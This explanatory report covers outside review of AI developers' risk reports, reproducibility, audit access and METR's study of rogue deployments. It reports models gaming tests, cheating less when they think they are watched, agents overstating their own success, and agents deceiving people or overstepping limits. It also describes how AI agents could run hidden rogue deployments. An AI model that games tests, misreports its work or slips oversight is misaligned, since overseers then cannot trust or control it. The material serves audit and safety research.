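| No argument that models would automate AI research first | Significant | The published report |
| Ruling out full automation doesn't rule out a dangerous speed-up | Significant | The published report |
| Staff may be poor judges of how AI affects their own work | Significant | Its own earlier experiments |
| The lowest available answer was "under 50%" | Significant | The questionnaire, which Anthropic shared privately |
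| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant | Private correspondence |
| Contacting only five people again may have biased the answers | Minor | The published system card |
| The survey's wording hinted at the expected answer | Minor | The questionnaire |
| Only 16 people took part | Minor | The published report |
| The report left out that the improvements to tools would be "modest" | Minor | The questionnaire and the report, side by side |

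A volunteer could therefore do much of this checking without special access. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, had already objected to the survey after reading the public system card, commenting "Yikes". But Mowshowitz couldn't have learned from the card that an answer was missing from the survey. The published report mentioned only a 50% threshold and didn't make clear that staff had no way to give a lower figure.

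### What fifteen answers can show

The lowest option on the questionnaire was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was one in a thousand had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 49%. So even if all fifteen answers were honest and well informed, they would fit any probability below 50%. A catastrophe would need several other things to go wrong as well, so its probability could still be very low, but the survey can't show that it is.

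The small number of people is a separate problem. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the fifteen were independent random draws from a large staff, and that a share *q* of that staff would have answered differently. The chance that all fifteen say "no" is then (1 − *q*)^15, which equals 5% when *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or about 18%. Fifteen "no" answers would thus be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with almost a fifth of the staff disagreeing. To lower that limit to 1%, Anthropic would need about 300 "no" answers and no "yes" answers.

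Anthropic deliberately chose people from different roles rather than at random, and colleagues with the same information can make the same mistakes. The 18% limit also applies to the share of employees who hold an opinion, not to the chance that the opinion is wrong.

The same idealised calculation gives a very different result for the first round of answers, where 5 out of 16 is 31%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 59%. Whether to believe the survey therefore depends much more on the follow-up messages than on the sample size.

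METR treated the small sample as a minor issue and the answer options as a significant one. That seems right, because even if a thousand people chose "under 50%", the range would still be 0 to 50%. METR suggested adding an option such as "under 1%" or letting people write in any percentage. It also recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, and a clearer account of how long participants had used the model and what access they had.

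A better form would not solve the problem of unreliable judgement. METR's controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity made it doubt that people can estimate such effects accurately. It was especially sceptical when people who had spent little time with a model guessed what it could do with better tools. Anthropic's own survey gives some reason for the same doubt, since participants' estimates of how much the model had raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Different kinds of work must explain some of that spread, but probably not all of it.

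### Agreeing for other reasons

METR (2026) said that on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, it "would likely disagree" that the risk was very low. It still accepted the conclusion, mainly because it had tested the model itself and because the model had been in public use for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it. These lowered METR's estimate of the risk, but not enough for it to accept the conclusion without the outside evidence.

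Months of public use without reports of automated research are fairly good evidence that a model can't do it, because many users would have had a reason to try and to boast if they succeeded. The evidence is weaker for companies that keep their research secret, including AI developers. It also comes too late to help anyone decide whether to release the model. When METR published its review in May, Anthropic already had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, that the February argument did not cover.

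METR published two versions of the review. It had sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and both finished versions on 27 April, under a confidentiality agreement that also let Anthropic veto publication. In the original version, METR assessed Anthropic's report as it stood on 27 April and found a significant issue with the information. In the updated version, METR assessed the report as it expected Anthropic to revise it, with the missing answer acknowledged and the word "modest" restored, and so rated the information "sufficient".

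METR rightly recommends reading the original. The ratings in the updated version are for a text that Anthropic had not yet published when METR wrote them, so someone who read only the updated version might never learn from the ratings that the first text was wrong. The audit standard AS 1215 guards against a similar loss of information by forbidding auditors to delete anything from a completed file.

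### Good information and weaker reasoning

The earlier METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) dealt with a longer argument about the same model. Sabotage here means that a model with access to an organisation's systems undermines its work in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for instance by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic went through eight ways this could happen and made four general claims:

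1. Its training was relatively unlikely to give the model dangerous, consistent goals of its own.
2. Its assessment of the model found no evidence of such goals.
3. The model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment.
4. The model's limited ability to reason in hidden ways and carry out long plans would make ambitious harm very difficult under the company's safeguards.

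METR read the argument without redactions, along with a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It then rated 15 claims. METR judged the information sufficient for all 14 claims where that rating applied, but found significant issues with the reasoning behind 7 of the 15. Anthropic had mostly described its evidence clearly, but had drawn stronger conclusions than METR thought the evidence supported.

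METR was "uncertain" only about the third claim. Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios, and a model may behave better when it recognises one. METR also knew about bad behaviour that the assessment had missed. While measuring how long a task each model could handle, it had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs, compared with five for the previous model, Opus 4.5. METR warns that the comparison is loose because its setup and checks for cheating differed between the two. The finding still gave METR a reason to suspect that other problems had gone unnoticed.

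METR still rated the second claim as sound. The claim is only that the assessment found nothing, which can be true even if the model hides its goals. A reader who wants to know whether the goals exist needs both the second and third claims. Working out which claims depend on each other is probably the most useful thing a reviewer can do with a long argument, and it requires no access to the model.

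METR could accept a conclusion while doubting some of the reasons for it because a conclusion doesn't always need every claim behind it to be true. If an argument has four independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, and the conclusion needs all four, the chance that they all hold is 0.9^4, or about 66%. If any one of them is enough, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.1^4, or 99.99%. Anthropic's argument is somewhere between these extremes. If the third claim fails and the model has bad goals, the fourth still gives some protection, because the model may lack the ability to do much with them. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but added that it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents.

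### Facts that stayed in private correspondence

Anthropic redacted five passages from the public version, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR had minor objections to two of the labels and thought Anthropic could safely have published some of the information in one passage. Otherwise it found the redactions reasonable, and they had little influence on its conclusions.

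Some facts that Anthropic had never put in the report made more of a difference. METR describes several of them:

- Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that people had looked over those tasks instead. With this and other details, METR reduced a significant issue to a minor one.
- The model refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models had. METR wanted to know why, and dropped the issue once Anthropic explained.
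- METR asked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned cheating when it cheated on impossible tasks. Anthropic replied that it generally did, and METR dropped that issue too.
- One published experiment measured how well the model could carry out a hidden task during ordinary work. Anthropic disclosed that the experiment had methodological faults and that the model would probably score lower than reported.

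The last of these is the most troubling, although the error made the model look more dangerous than it was. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults. A member of the public who had only Anthropic's report would have accepted the figure as correct.

METR assessed Anthropic's redactions, but not whether Anthropic should have included these facts. A rating of "sufficient" for information therefore means that METR was satisfied after getting answers to its questions. A reader without those answers may reasonably be less satisfied. The state laws on frontier developers have a similar weakness, since they require a developer to explain a redaction but not an omission from a summary.

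Anthropic did add one private answer to its report. It had left out the model's score on one test because it thought the test had failed to bring out the model's full ability. It told METR privately that the score was low, then added information on this to a revised version. The revision also dealt with two significant issues and six minor ones. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had supported its first claim mainly with arguments about reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, when bad goals might also come from earlier stages. METR rated the revised claim "sufficient". METR (2026) advised people to read its review of the first version, and did so again in May.

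### The 2025 pilot

METR used the same three ratings in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered the older models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. METR interviewed key employees and had Anthropic complete a checklist of assumptions the argument needed. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. METR also asked Anthropic to summarise what it had redacted about how its models differed. Anthropic then acknowledged in the public report that METR had received an estimate and some details on this, but kept both redacted. METR thought these redactions were appropriate, although they were the only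 ones that mattered to its assessment.

In the pilot, METR thought the evidence in the report was rigorous enough to support the main conclusion. By March it was also relying on weeks of public use, and by May it would probably have disagreed without outside evidence. The three reviews cover different arguments, so they don't show that Anthropic became less careful. A more likely explanation is that weaker models are easier to clear. When a model fails at long tasks, a developer can publish the failures, but when a model passes most of the available tests, the developer has to rely on opinions. METR has since looked for evidence beyond such documents in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four developers.

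### An aircraft that was "safe anyway"

Other industries have written similar arguments, called safety cases, for decades. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. One of the worst was written for the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The design had carried this risk for more than 30 years. The manufacturer had finished the aircraft's safety case the year before, and it should have identified the danger.

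Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. According to the passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the safety case took nearly four years, cost over £400,000 and "missed the key dangers". Those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so writing the case became a matter of paperwork.

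Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, describes how officials signed off the Nimrod aircraft's safety case during a PowerPoint session. The safety case left 40% of the risks without a proper solution, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. It didn't address the lack of a fire suppression system in a compartment where fuel and hot pipes were close together. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped to write it, and very few knew it existed.

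Haddon-Cave also criticised auditors of military safety cases because they tended to check the process and ignore the substance. A witness at an earlier inquiry into a British rail crash had made the same complaint, saying that auditors seldom asked whether a safety case was adequate. METR does ask whether Anthropic's reports are adequate, but the auditors that Illinois will require have no duty to do so.

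Anthropic avoided some of the mistakes made in the Nimrod safety case. It wrote its argument in-house, admitted that it was running out of tests, and consulted staff in a range of roles. But when it surveyed staff about abilities "we don't expect to see", it started by assuming the answer, much as the Nimrod's engineers did. Haddon-Cave wanted the military to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of trying to prove there were none. Anthropic already calls its document a risk report and still assumed the answer, so changing the name is not enough.

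The Nimrod case also gives reason for caution about METR's use of public deployment without incident as evidence. Thirty years of successful flights persuaded people that the aircraft was safe, but the kind of leak that could cause a disaster had just not happened yet. Public use without incident is better evidence about whether a model can automate research, because many people would be trying to make it do so. Sabotage might be rare or depend on unusual circumstances, so a few weeks without incident are weak evidence against it, much as the Nimrod's flying record was weak evidence of safety.

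### Why developers should still write these arguments

The Nimrod's safety case reassured people without protecting them, but Haddon-Cave still supported written safety arguments. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes him calling safety cases "invaluable" when used properly, and finding that one written with proper skill and care would have caught the fire risk and saved the aircraft. He wanted shorter documents, written in plain language with the help of maintainers and operators. The British military kept its safety cases, and the MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, its manual for writing them, uses the Nimrod as an example of what can go wrong.

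The main advantage of a written argument is that other people can find mistakes in it. If Anthropic had published only its test scores and a conclusion that the system was safe, METR could have called the evidence weak but could not have shown where the reasoning failed. Because Anthropic set out its steps, METR could accept the claim about full automation, question whether that claim was enough, and trace the weakness to a box marked "under 50%".

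One could fairly object that all this improves the document more than the model. Adding the word "modest" to a sentence doesn't make anyone safer, and a developer that learns what reviewers look for may simply write more persuasive reports. Fewer issues in a revised version are therefore weak evidence of lower risk. But people rely partly on these documents when they decide whether to release, buy or regulate a model, and they will decide better if the documents are accurate. Several of METR's recommendations also go beyond wording. One is to build tests that could show what a model can't do.

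Anthropic has since corrected its February report's assessment of a danger that METR had not reviewed. In its August risk report, covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company disclosed that filters against help with biological weapons had not run for eleven months on its platforms for collecting human feedback. The February report had not considered these platforms. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse, but raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". An outsider checking the February argument line by line would have had little chance of finding the gap, since Anthropic had overlooked it too.

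The August report also raised the rating for risk from automated research to "low", from "very low" in February. Webull (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements in its models. A trust with a role in the company's governance can now demand an outside review of these reports, but The Next Web noted that the trust had not yet done so.

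## Rebuilding a model or a test result from its documents

Reproducing a result means getting it again from the written account, and it is the strictest test of whether that account is complete. Close readers can still miss a gap because they fill in small omissions without noticing. Someone who tries to repeat the work is much more likely to find the gap, because at some point they have to enter a number and can't continue if the document doesn't provide it.

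### Running, retraining and rebuilding

Suppose a team reports that its new method trains a model to classify satellite photographs with 79% accuracy. A stranger could try to reproduce this in three ways:

- Rerun: run the team's code on the team's trained model and see whether it scores 79%.
- Retrain: use the team's code and data to train a new model, then test it.
- Rebuild: write new code from the team's description, then train and test a model with it.

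Rerunning the team's code reveals the least about the document. An outsider can run the code without understanding the method, and any bug in it will affect the second result as it did the first. Rebuilding from the document tests whether the description is complete and matches what the team did. But a failed rebuild is hard to interpret, since the description may be incomplete, the outsider may have made a mistake, or the original result may be wrong.

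Attempts to reproduce a result often fail even with the published code and data. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) reports that Arvan, Pina and Parde tried this in 2022 with eight papers on language processing and succeeded with 25% of them.

An outsider also has to decide what counts as the same result, because training involves random choices and a language model's replies vary. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests, and two testers each draw 500 requests at random from the same large collection. Chance alone would make their scores differ by up to about 1.7 percentage points in 95% of such comparisons. Testers should set the acceptable difference before they start, or they may be tempted to accept whatever they get.

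### One person and 255 papers

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports how often rebuilding works. Between 2012 and 2017, Raff tried to implement the methods in 255 machine-learning papers without looking at the original code. Raff generally counted an attempt as a success if the new code confirmed at least 75% of a paper's claims. By this standard, 162 attempts (63.5%) succeeded.

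Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and its reproduction, and found that ten were related to success. The strongest predictor was readability, which Raff defined as the number of readings needed to write a full implementation. Every paper that needed only one reading was reproducible. This relationship is partly circular, since people reread a paper when they are struggling to reproduce it.

Raff succeeded more often when a paper gave its hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, such as how far each step adjusts the weights. He also succeeded more often when a paper had more tables, perhaps because they give exact numbers to aim for, and less often when it had more equations per page. A short list of steps can look complete but leave out what the reader needs, and Raff had less success with papers that outlined their method this way than with papers that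 gave a detailed outline or none.

Raff tried to reproduce papers without using their code, and whether that code had been released made no significant difference to the outcome. Publishing code is still worthwhile, but it doesn't seem to affect how well people describe their methods.

Raff wrote to authors with questions about 50 papers, and reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied but only 1 of the 24 whose authors did not.

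Replies probably don't explain the whole gap. Authors who answer questions may also write more careful papers, and Raff suggests that a reply may have made the reproducer try harder. Raff also seems to have contacted authors mainly about difficult papers, since the success rate was 46% for these 50 papers and 68% for the other 205. But the gap is so large that the replies probably helped, as Naur would have expected. An outside reviewer who gets stuck should therefore ask the developer early instead of repeatedly rereading the document.

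The study is now mostly of historical interest. One person made all the attempts, the newest papers are from 2017, and some of the methods were so well known that lecture notes explained them. But Raff never managed to reproduce a paper that needed a computer cluster, even with access to one, which is still a warning for anyone who wants to rebuild a large model.

### Agents that rebuild papers

AI agents can now do much of this work. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference and asked them to reproduce the results from scratch. The agents could search the internet but not use the original authors' code. Each had to submit its code with a script that ran everything, and the researchers ran that script on a fresh machine so that an agent couldn't simply type in the right answers.

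The researchers worked with an author of each paper to divide it into small requirements, 8,316 in all. Each concerned whether the code was correct, whether it ran, or whether the results matched the paper's. A language model marked each requirement as pass or fail, and the final score was a weighted average of these marks.

The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% in the best of three attempts after 48 hours of work, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. Most of the models often stopped early, treating either the work as finished or a problem as unsolvable.

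Scores have since risen a lot. In August 2026, Qwen, the team that builds Alibaba's models, published results on Code-Dev, a shorter version of the test in which the judge only reads the code and nobody checks whether it produces the right results. Qwen reported 93.0% for its own Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Claude Fable 5. These scores are better compared with the 43.4% that o1 scored on Code-Dev in 2025 than with the 21.0%, but even the Code-Dev comparison is rough because the judge and the agent's setup have changed. The newer scores show that agents can write most of the code a paper calls for, but they don't measure how often that code reproduces the paper's results.

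*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) checked one central result from each of 100 papers from 2025. The researchers fixed in advance how close an agent had to get to each result, and grouped the papers by what the original authors had released.

| What the authors released | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 33 | 27% |
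| No code, though the data was public | 33 | 15% |

The researchers tested four fairly cheap agents, running each once per paper, and left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. The best current agents would probably do much better, so the percentages matter less than the differences between groups. All four agents did worst when they had no code. The difference between the first two groups could be due to chance.

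Successful agents that had to rebuild a method usually checked each new part against a number in the paper before using much computing time on it. The most common mistake, made in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to write the whole method without any of these checks. This suggests that developers could improve technical documentation with little effort by reporting a few intermediate results as well as the final score. An outsider could then find where their version went wrong.

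### What better agents change for reviewers

Attempts to reproduce a claim are now cheap. Salunkhe and colleagues spent an average of about $12 per attempt and $66 per confirmed success, while Raff's longest attempt took four and a half years of intermittent work. A volunteer reviewer can therefore try to reproduce many claims and use their own time to examine the ones that fail.

In 2026, Hugging Face organised an effort to reproduce papers from the ICML conference. According to Plushcap's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, a summary of the organisers' account, 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers in 19 days. They fully reproduced 266, or 12%, and confirmed at least one claim in about half. Many other cases remained unresolved because files were missing or the tests were too small in scale. The participants also found real errors, including a mismatch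 between a method's code and its mathematical description that rerunning the code would not have revealed.

Some of the participants' error reports were wrong, and separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Agents can also misreport their own success. One agent in the RECLAIM study reported 43 reproductions, but the judge confirmed only 10 of its attempts. A reviewer who uses an agent should therefore keep its logs and check them before accusing a developer.

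Agents can fill some gaps in a document, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, sort these gaps by how an agent can fill them:

1. The authors assumed that readers knew earlier work. An agent can look at the code of the papers they cite.
2. The detail comes from practical experience, such as how to keep training stable. An agent can run the code, see what goes wrong and try again.
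3. Everyone in the field does something the same way and nobody writes it down. An agent can compare many similar projects.

On 40 recent papers, their system came within about 10% of the performance of the original code on average.

Their definition of this unwritten knowledge covers only what an agent could eventually recover from such sources, so it leaves out facts that exist only inside a company. An agent can guess a common hyperparameter and check the guess with a trial run. But if a developer doesn't say which documents it removed from its training data, or which awkward requests it dropped from a safety test, even a skilled agent can't recover that information. PaperBench avoids much of this problem because the original authors supplied clarifications for each paper, which people reading a system card don't get.

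Better agents may make a poor document harder to recognise. An agent can adjust its guesses until its score matches the published one, so the match may depend more on the agent than on the document. Reviewers should ask the agent to list everything it had to guess, since that list may be more useful than the score. Developers could do the same before publishing, using an agent with no access to internal files as an inexpensive substitute for the outside reader described in audit standards. They could then add the details the agent had to guess.

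### DeepSeek-R1 and OLMo

Outsiders have also tried to rebuild whole models. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The company published the weights and a report on its method, but not the training data or training code. Hugging Face soon started Open-R1, a project to reconstruct the missing parts.

Some of this was fairly easy because DeepSeek had released the weights. Hugging Face ran DeepSeek's smaller models and got close to their published scores. DeepSeek had made those models by training existing ones on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1 had helped to produce. Hugging Face didn't have the examples, so it used R1 to write new ones. In May 2025 it released 350,000 of these, along with a small model that performed about as well as DeepSeek's equivalent.

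Reproducing the reinforcement learning was harder. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied the published method to the same 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek used in one of its experiments. They scored 30% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with DeepSeek's 47%. After making four changes of their own, in a system they called DAPO, they reached 50%. The changes worked, but the result does not show that DeepSeek had made the same ones. DeepSeek later added technical details when *Nature* reviewed its paper, another sign that direct questions can obtain what a report leaves out.

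Outsiders could also change R1. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity trained it further so that it would answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. Perplexity could do this without DeepSeek's training data, but without that data it couldn't look up which examples had caused the refusals. Instead, it had experts list about 300 censored topics, and the model might still refuse questions on any topic they missed.

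The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, releases far more with its OLMo models. Outsiders get the weights, training data, code and training logs, as well as checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer et al., 2025) compares two of these checkpoints from a small OLMo model, one saved after training on 2.3 trillion tokens (pieces of text) and the other after 3 trillion. The researchers trained both to follow instructions, and the 3-trillion-token version did over 2% worse on several standard tests. Someone with only the final weights could not have made this comparison, or known that an earlier version might be a better starting point for adapting the model.

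| | DeepSeek-R1 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders had | Final weights and a report on the method | Weights, data, code, logs and checkpoints |
| What they had to guess | The training examples, many settings and how DeepSeek filtered its data | Mainly the reasons for choices that nobody wrote down |
| What they could change or repair | Train the model further, or use it to train smaller ones | The same, and also search the data for the source of a fault, remove it and retrain from an earlier checkpoint |

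R1 was a much stronger reasoner than the OLMo models available at the time, so a maintainer might reasonably have preferred it despite the missing records. OLMo's openness doesn't make its weights readable, so a maintainer who finds a false medical statement in its training data still has to run an experiment to learn whether that statement caused a wrong answer. OLMo's records make that experiment possible, but a maintainer using R1 can't even search the training data for the statement.

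### Repeating a test of someone else's model

Most outside reviewers will never rebuild a model, but they may want to repeat a test of one. That should be much easier, provided they know how the first tester set the model up. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined how often researchers report this setup, using 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding and other fields. Among the 12,668 that allowed a comparison with the best model available at the time, the typical paper tested a considerably weaker one.

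Their figures on settings come from a smaller set of papers whose full text they could get. Of the 524 that tested a model capable of reasoning, only 111 (21.2%) disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. A language model extracted this information, so the share may be slightly wrong, but a small error would not change the finding that most of these papers left the setting out.

Reasoning often improves a model's score on difficult questions. Suppose a paper reports that a model diagnosed 60% of cases correctly but doesn't mention whether reasoning was on. A hospital repeats the test with reasoning on and gets 75%. The hospital can't tell whether the first result was wrong or both results are right for different settings.

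Trying every setting doesn't always solve the problem. If the paper also leaves out whether the model could search the web, and its date fits three versions of the model, there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 possible setups. The hospital could try to test all twelve, but several might score close to 60%, and the developer might have withdrawn one of the versions. Only 18.4% of the full papers that Gringras and Salahshoor examined gave the date of the test.

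Some fields report some details more often. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a review of 159 medical papers in leading journals, of which 96.9% gave the model's version but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt. They propose a 13-item checklist that would cover such settings. Most of these settings take only a few words to report, so there is little excuse for omitting them from papers or from the test results in system cards.

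### The cost of retraining, and what a matching score shows

Few outsiders could retrain a frontier model even if its developer published everything. If an H100, a common AI chip, performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, retraining a model at the American state laws' threshold of 10^26 calculations would take about 70 million chip-hours. At the $2 an hour that Salunkhe and colleagues assumed, one attempt would cost about $140 million, excluding staff. They limited the largest experiments they gave their agents to 96 chip-hours.

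Outsiders can retrain smaller models to check parts of a developer's argument, such as whether a filter removes knowledge of dangerous viruses. This is useful evidence, but a filter that works on a small model may fail on a large one that can work out the missing facts. Outsiders will usually only be able to repeat tests on the frontier model itself.

Repeating a test exactly can't show that it measures the right thing. An outsider who repeated the invented refusal test with the same requests, model and grading rule would probably get about 98% again. This would confirm that the developer had counted correctly, but the dropped requests would still be missing and the grader would make the same mistakes.

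The stranger would learn more by writing new requests and a new grading rule from the developer's description of what the test was meant to measure. If the new score were 91%, the stranger and the developer could compare the requests and grades one by one and find out why it differed from the original score.

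## Comparing the documents with the developer's internal systems

A reviewer can repeat a test of a model with little more than permission to send it requests. But many claims in a developer's documents concern things the reviewer can't check that way, such as whether the company monitors its own AI agents. To check those, the reviewer needs more access to the company.

### Five levels of access

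| What the reviewer has | A claim they can now check | How | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | "Our tests support the conclusion that the risk is low" | Redo the calculations and follow each step of the argument | That the documents describe what happened |
| Answers from staff | "We chose the threshold before we saw the results" | Ask several people separately and compare their accounts with dated records | Whatever staff don't know or won't discuss |
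| Queries to the model | "The model refuses disguised requests for help with weapons" | Write new requests and send them | That the model behaves the same way outside tests |
| Weights and internals | "Training removed the model's knowledge of dangerous viruses" | Train a copy on a few examples and see whether the knowledge returns | That customers use a model with the same weights |
| The developer's live systems | "We monitor all our internal agents" | Compare a sample of the agents' work with the monitoring records | Anything outside the part they may inspect |

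A reviewer can have one of the deeper kinds of access without the others. A small firm that downloads an open model has the model's weights but nobody to ask about them. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) therefore classifies investigators by what they can access. An outside regulator typically sees only inputs and outputs, while a company that deploys someone else's model also has its own logs and instructions, so the hospital engineer may know more than the regulator after a failure.

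Evaluators also need enough time with a model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats time as separate from access to the model and information about it. Evaluators' time with a model has ranged from none before release to more than 20 working days. The evaluator Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which leaves little time to design a new test, find a mistake in it and run it again.

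### Is it enough to query the model?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit requires more than black-box access, which lets an auditor send requests and read the replies. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers everything inside the model and lets the auditor train it further. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

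The blogger mathbabe, who audits algorithms for a living, replied to each of the paper's five objections to black-box audits in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024).

| Casper and colleagues' objection | mathbabe's reply |
|---|---|
| Nobody can try every input, so auditors guess which ones matter and miss unusual failures | Auditors can use all the historical data on how a system treated real people |
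| Auditors can't study the parts separately, such as a model without its filters | An audit should establish whether something is going wrong, not where |
| A system can pass the tests while its reasoning is flawed | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests |
| Explanations based on inputs and outputs are often wrong | Explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, so auditors should test for harm |
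| The results give little help with repairs | Auditors who also made repairs would have a conflict of interest |

mathbabe seems mostly right about lending algorithms with years of past decisions. But a new language model has no such history before release, and the worst harms may be too rare to appear in a system's history at all. An auditor who obtains a company's records also has more than black-box access, as Casper and colleagues define it. An outside maintainer often needs to know why a system fails, even though an auditor may not.

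White-box access mainly helps auditors find failures that ordinary requests would miss. With the weights, they can rely less on trial and error, because they can calculate how a small change to an input would affect the output and use this to search for inputs that make the model fail. They can also train a copy of the model further. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. A model that refuses every harmful request may therefore still be able to fulfill them.

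Casper and colleagues' argument about reading a model's internals is weaker. To find out whether a model flatters users by agreeing with their politics, they suggest checking whether a classifier can tell from the model's internal activity if the user said they were conservative or liberal. If it can't, that is better evidence against this kind of flattery than a set of sample conversations. But a capable model's internal activity will probably reflect what the user has just said, so the classifier would usually succeed, and the auditor would still not know whether the information had affected the model's answers.

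*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues the opposite, that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit and carries fewer risks than deeper access. It also holds that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice. Two findings now cast doubt on that guarantee. In peralice's honeypot test, a model cheated far less when told that it was in a benchmark. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the research group Transluce had given models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab, though the effects were small on average.

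### Security objections

The usual objection to deeper access is that weights or trade secrets could leak. Casper and colleagues offer three kinds of protection:

- Technical: auditors run their analyses on the developer's servers through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights. They could also develop a test on a mock version of the model and submit it to run on the real one.
- Physical: auditors work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which has over 300 inspectors, also relies on visits to sites.
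- Legal: contracts and professional rules punish leaks and limit conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing.

They add that employees may be a bigger danger than auditors, since rival developers regularly try to recruit them. This is a fair point about know-how, but it doesn't address the risk of an auditor's computer being compromised.

The technical protections are also unfinished. Some internal measurements could let an auditor reconstruct the weights without copying them, so a developer needs a way to challenge particular requests. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tried a system that protects both the model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use. For now, working on site is probably the most practical way to inspect the most sensitive material.

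### METR's review of four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, combined several levels of access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. A system card for a single product is poorly suited to this question, because a company's most capable model may not be on sale and the answer depends on how the company uses and monitors that model. METR therefore assessed each company's use of AI between 16 February and 16 March 2026, regardless of what the company released in that time.

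The review worked roughly as follows:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning.
2. Each company answered a detailed questionnaire that METR had designed, and supplied other nonpublic information. The questions covered what the models could do, how staff used them and how the company monitored them.
3. METR combined the answers with its own tests, public sources and the findings of a separate inspection at Anthropic.
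4. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided how much of its nonpublic information METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

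METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the evidence behind each part of this.

| Question and answer | What came from testing | What came from companies and public documents |
|---|---|---|
| Means: agents could finish software projects that take people days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth | Six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended tasks | How the companies used agents; public information about their performance |
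| Motive: on hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, but METR knew of no extreme attempt to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios | Cheating in METR's own tasks | Incidents in system cards and private reports; what training rewarded; the companies' own experiments |
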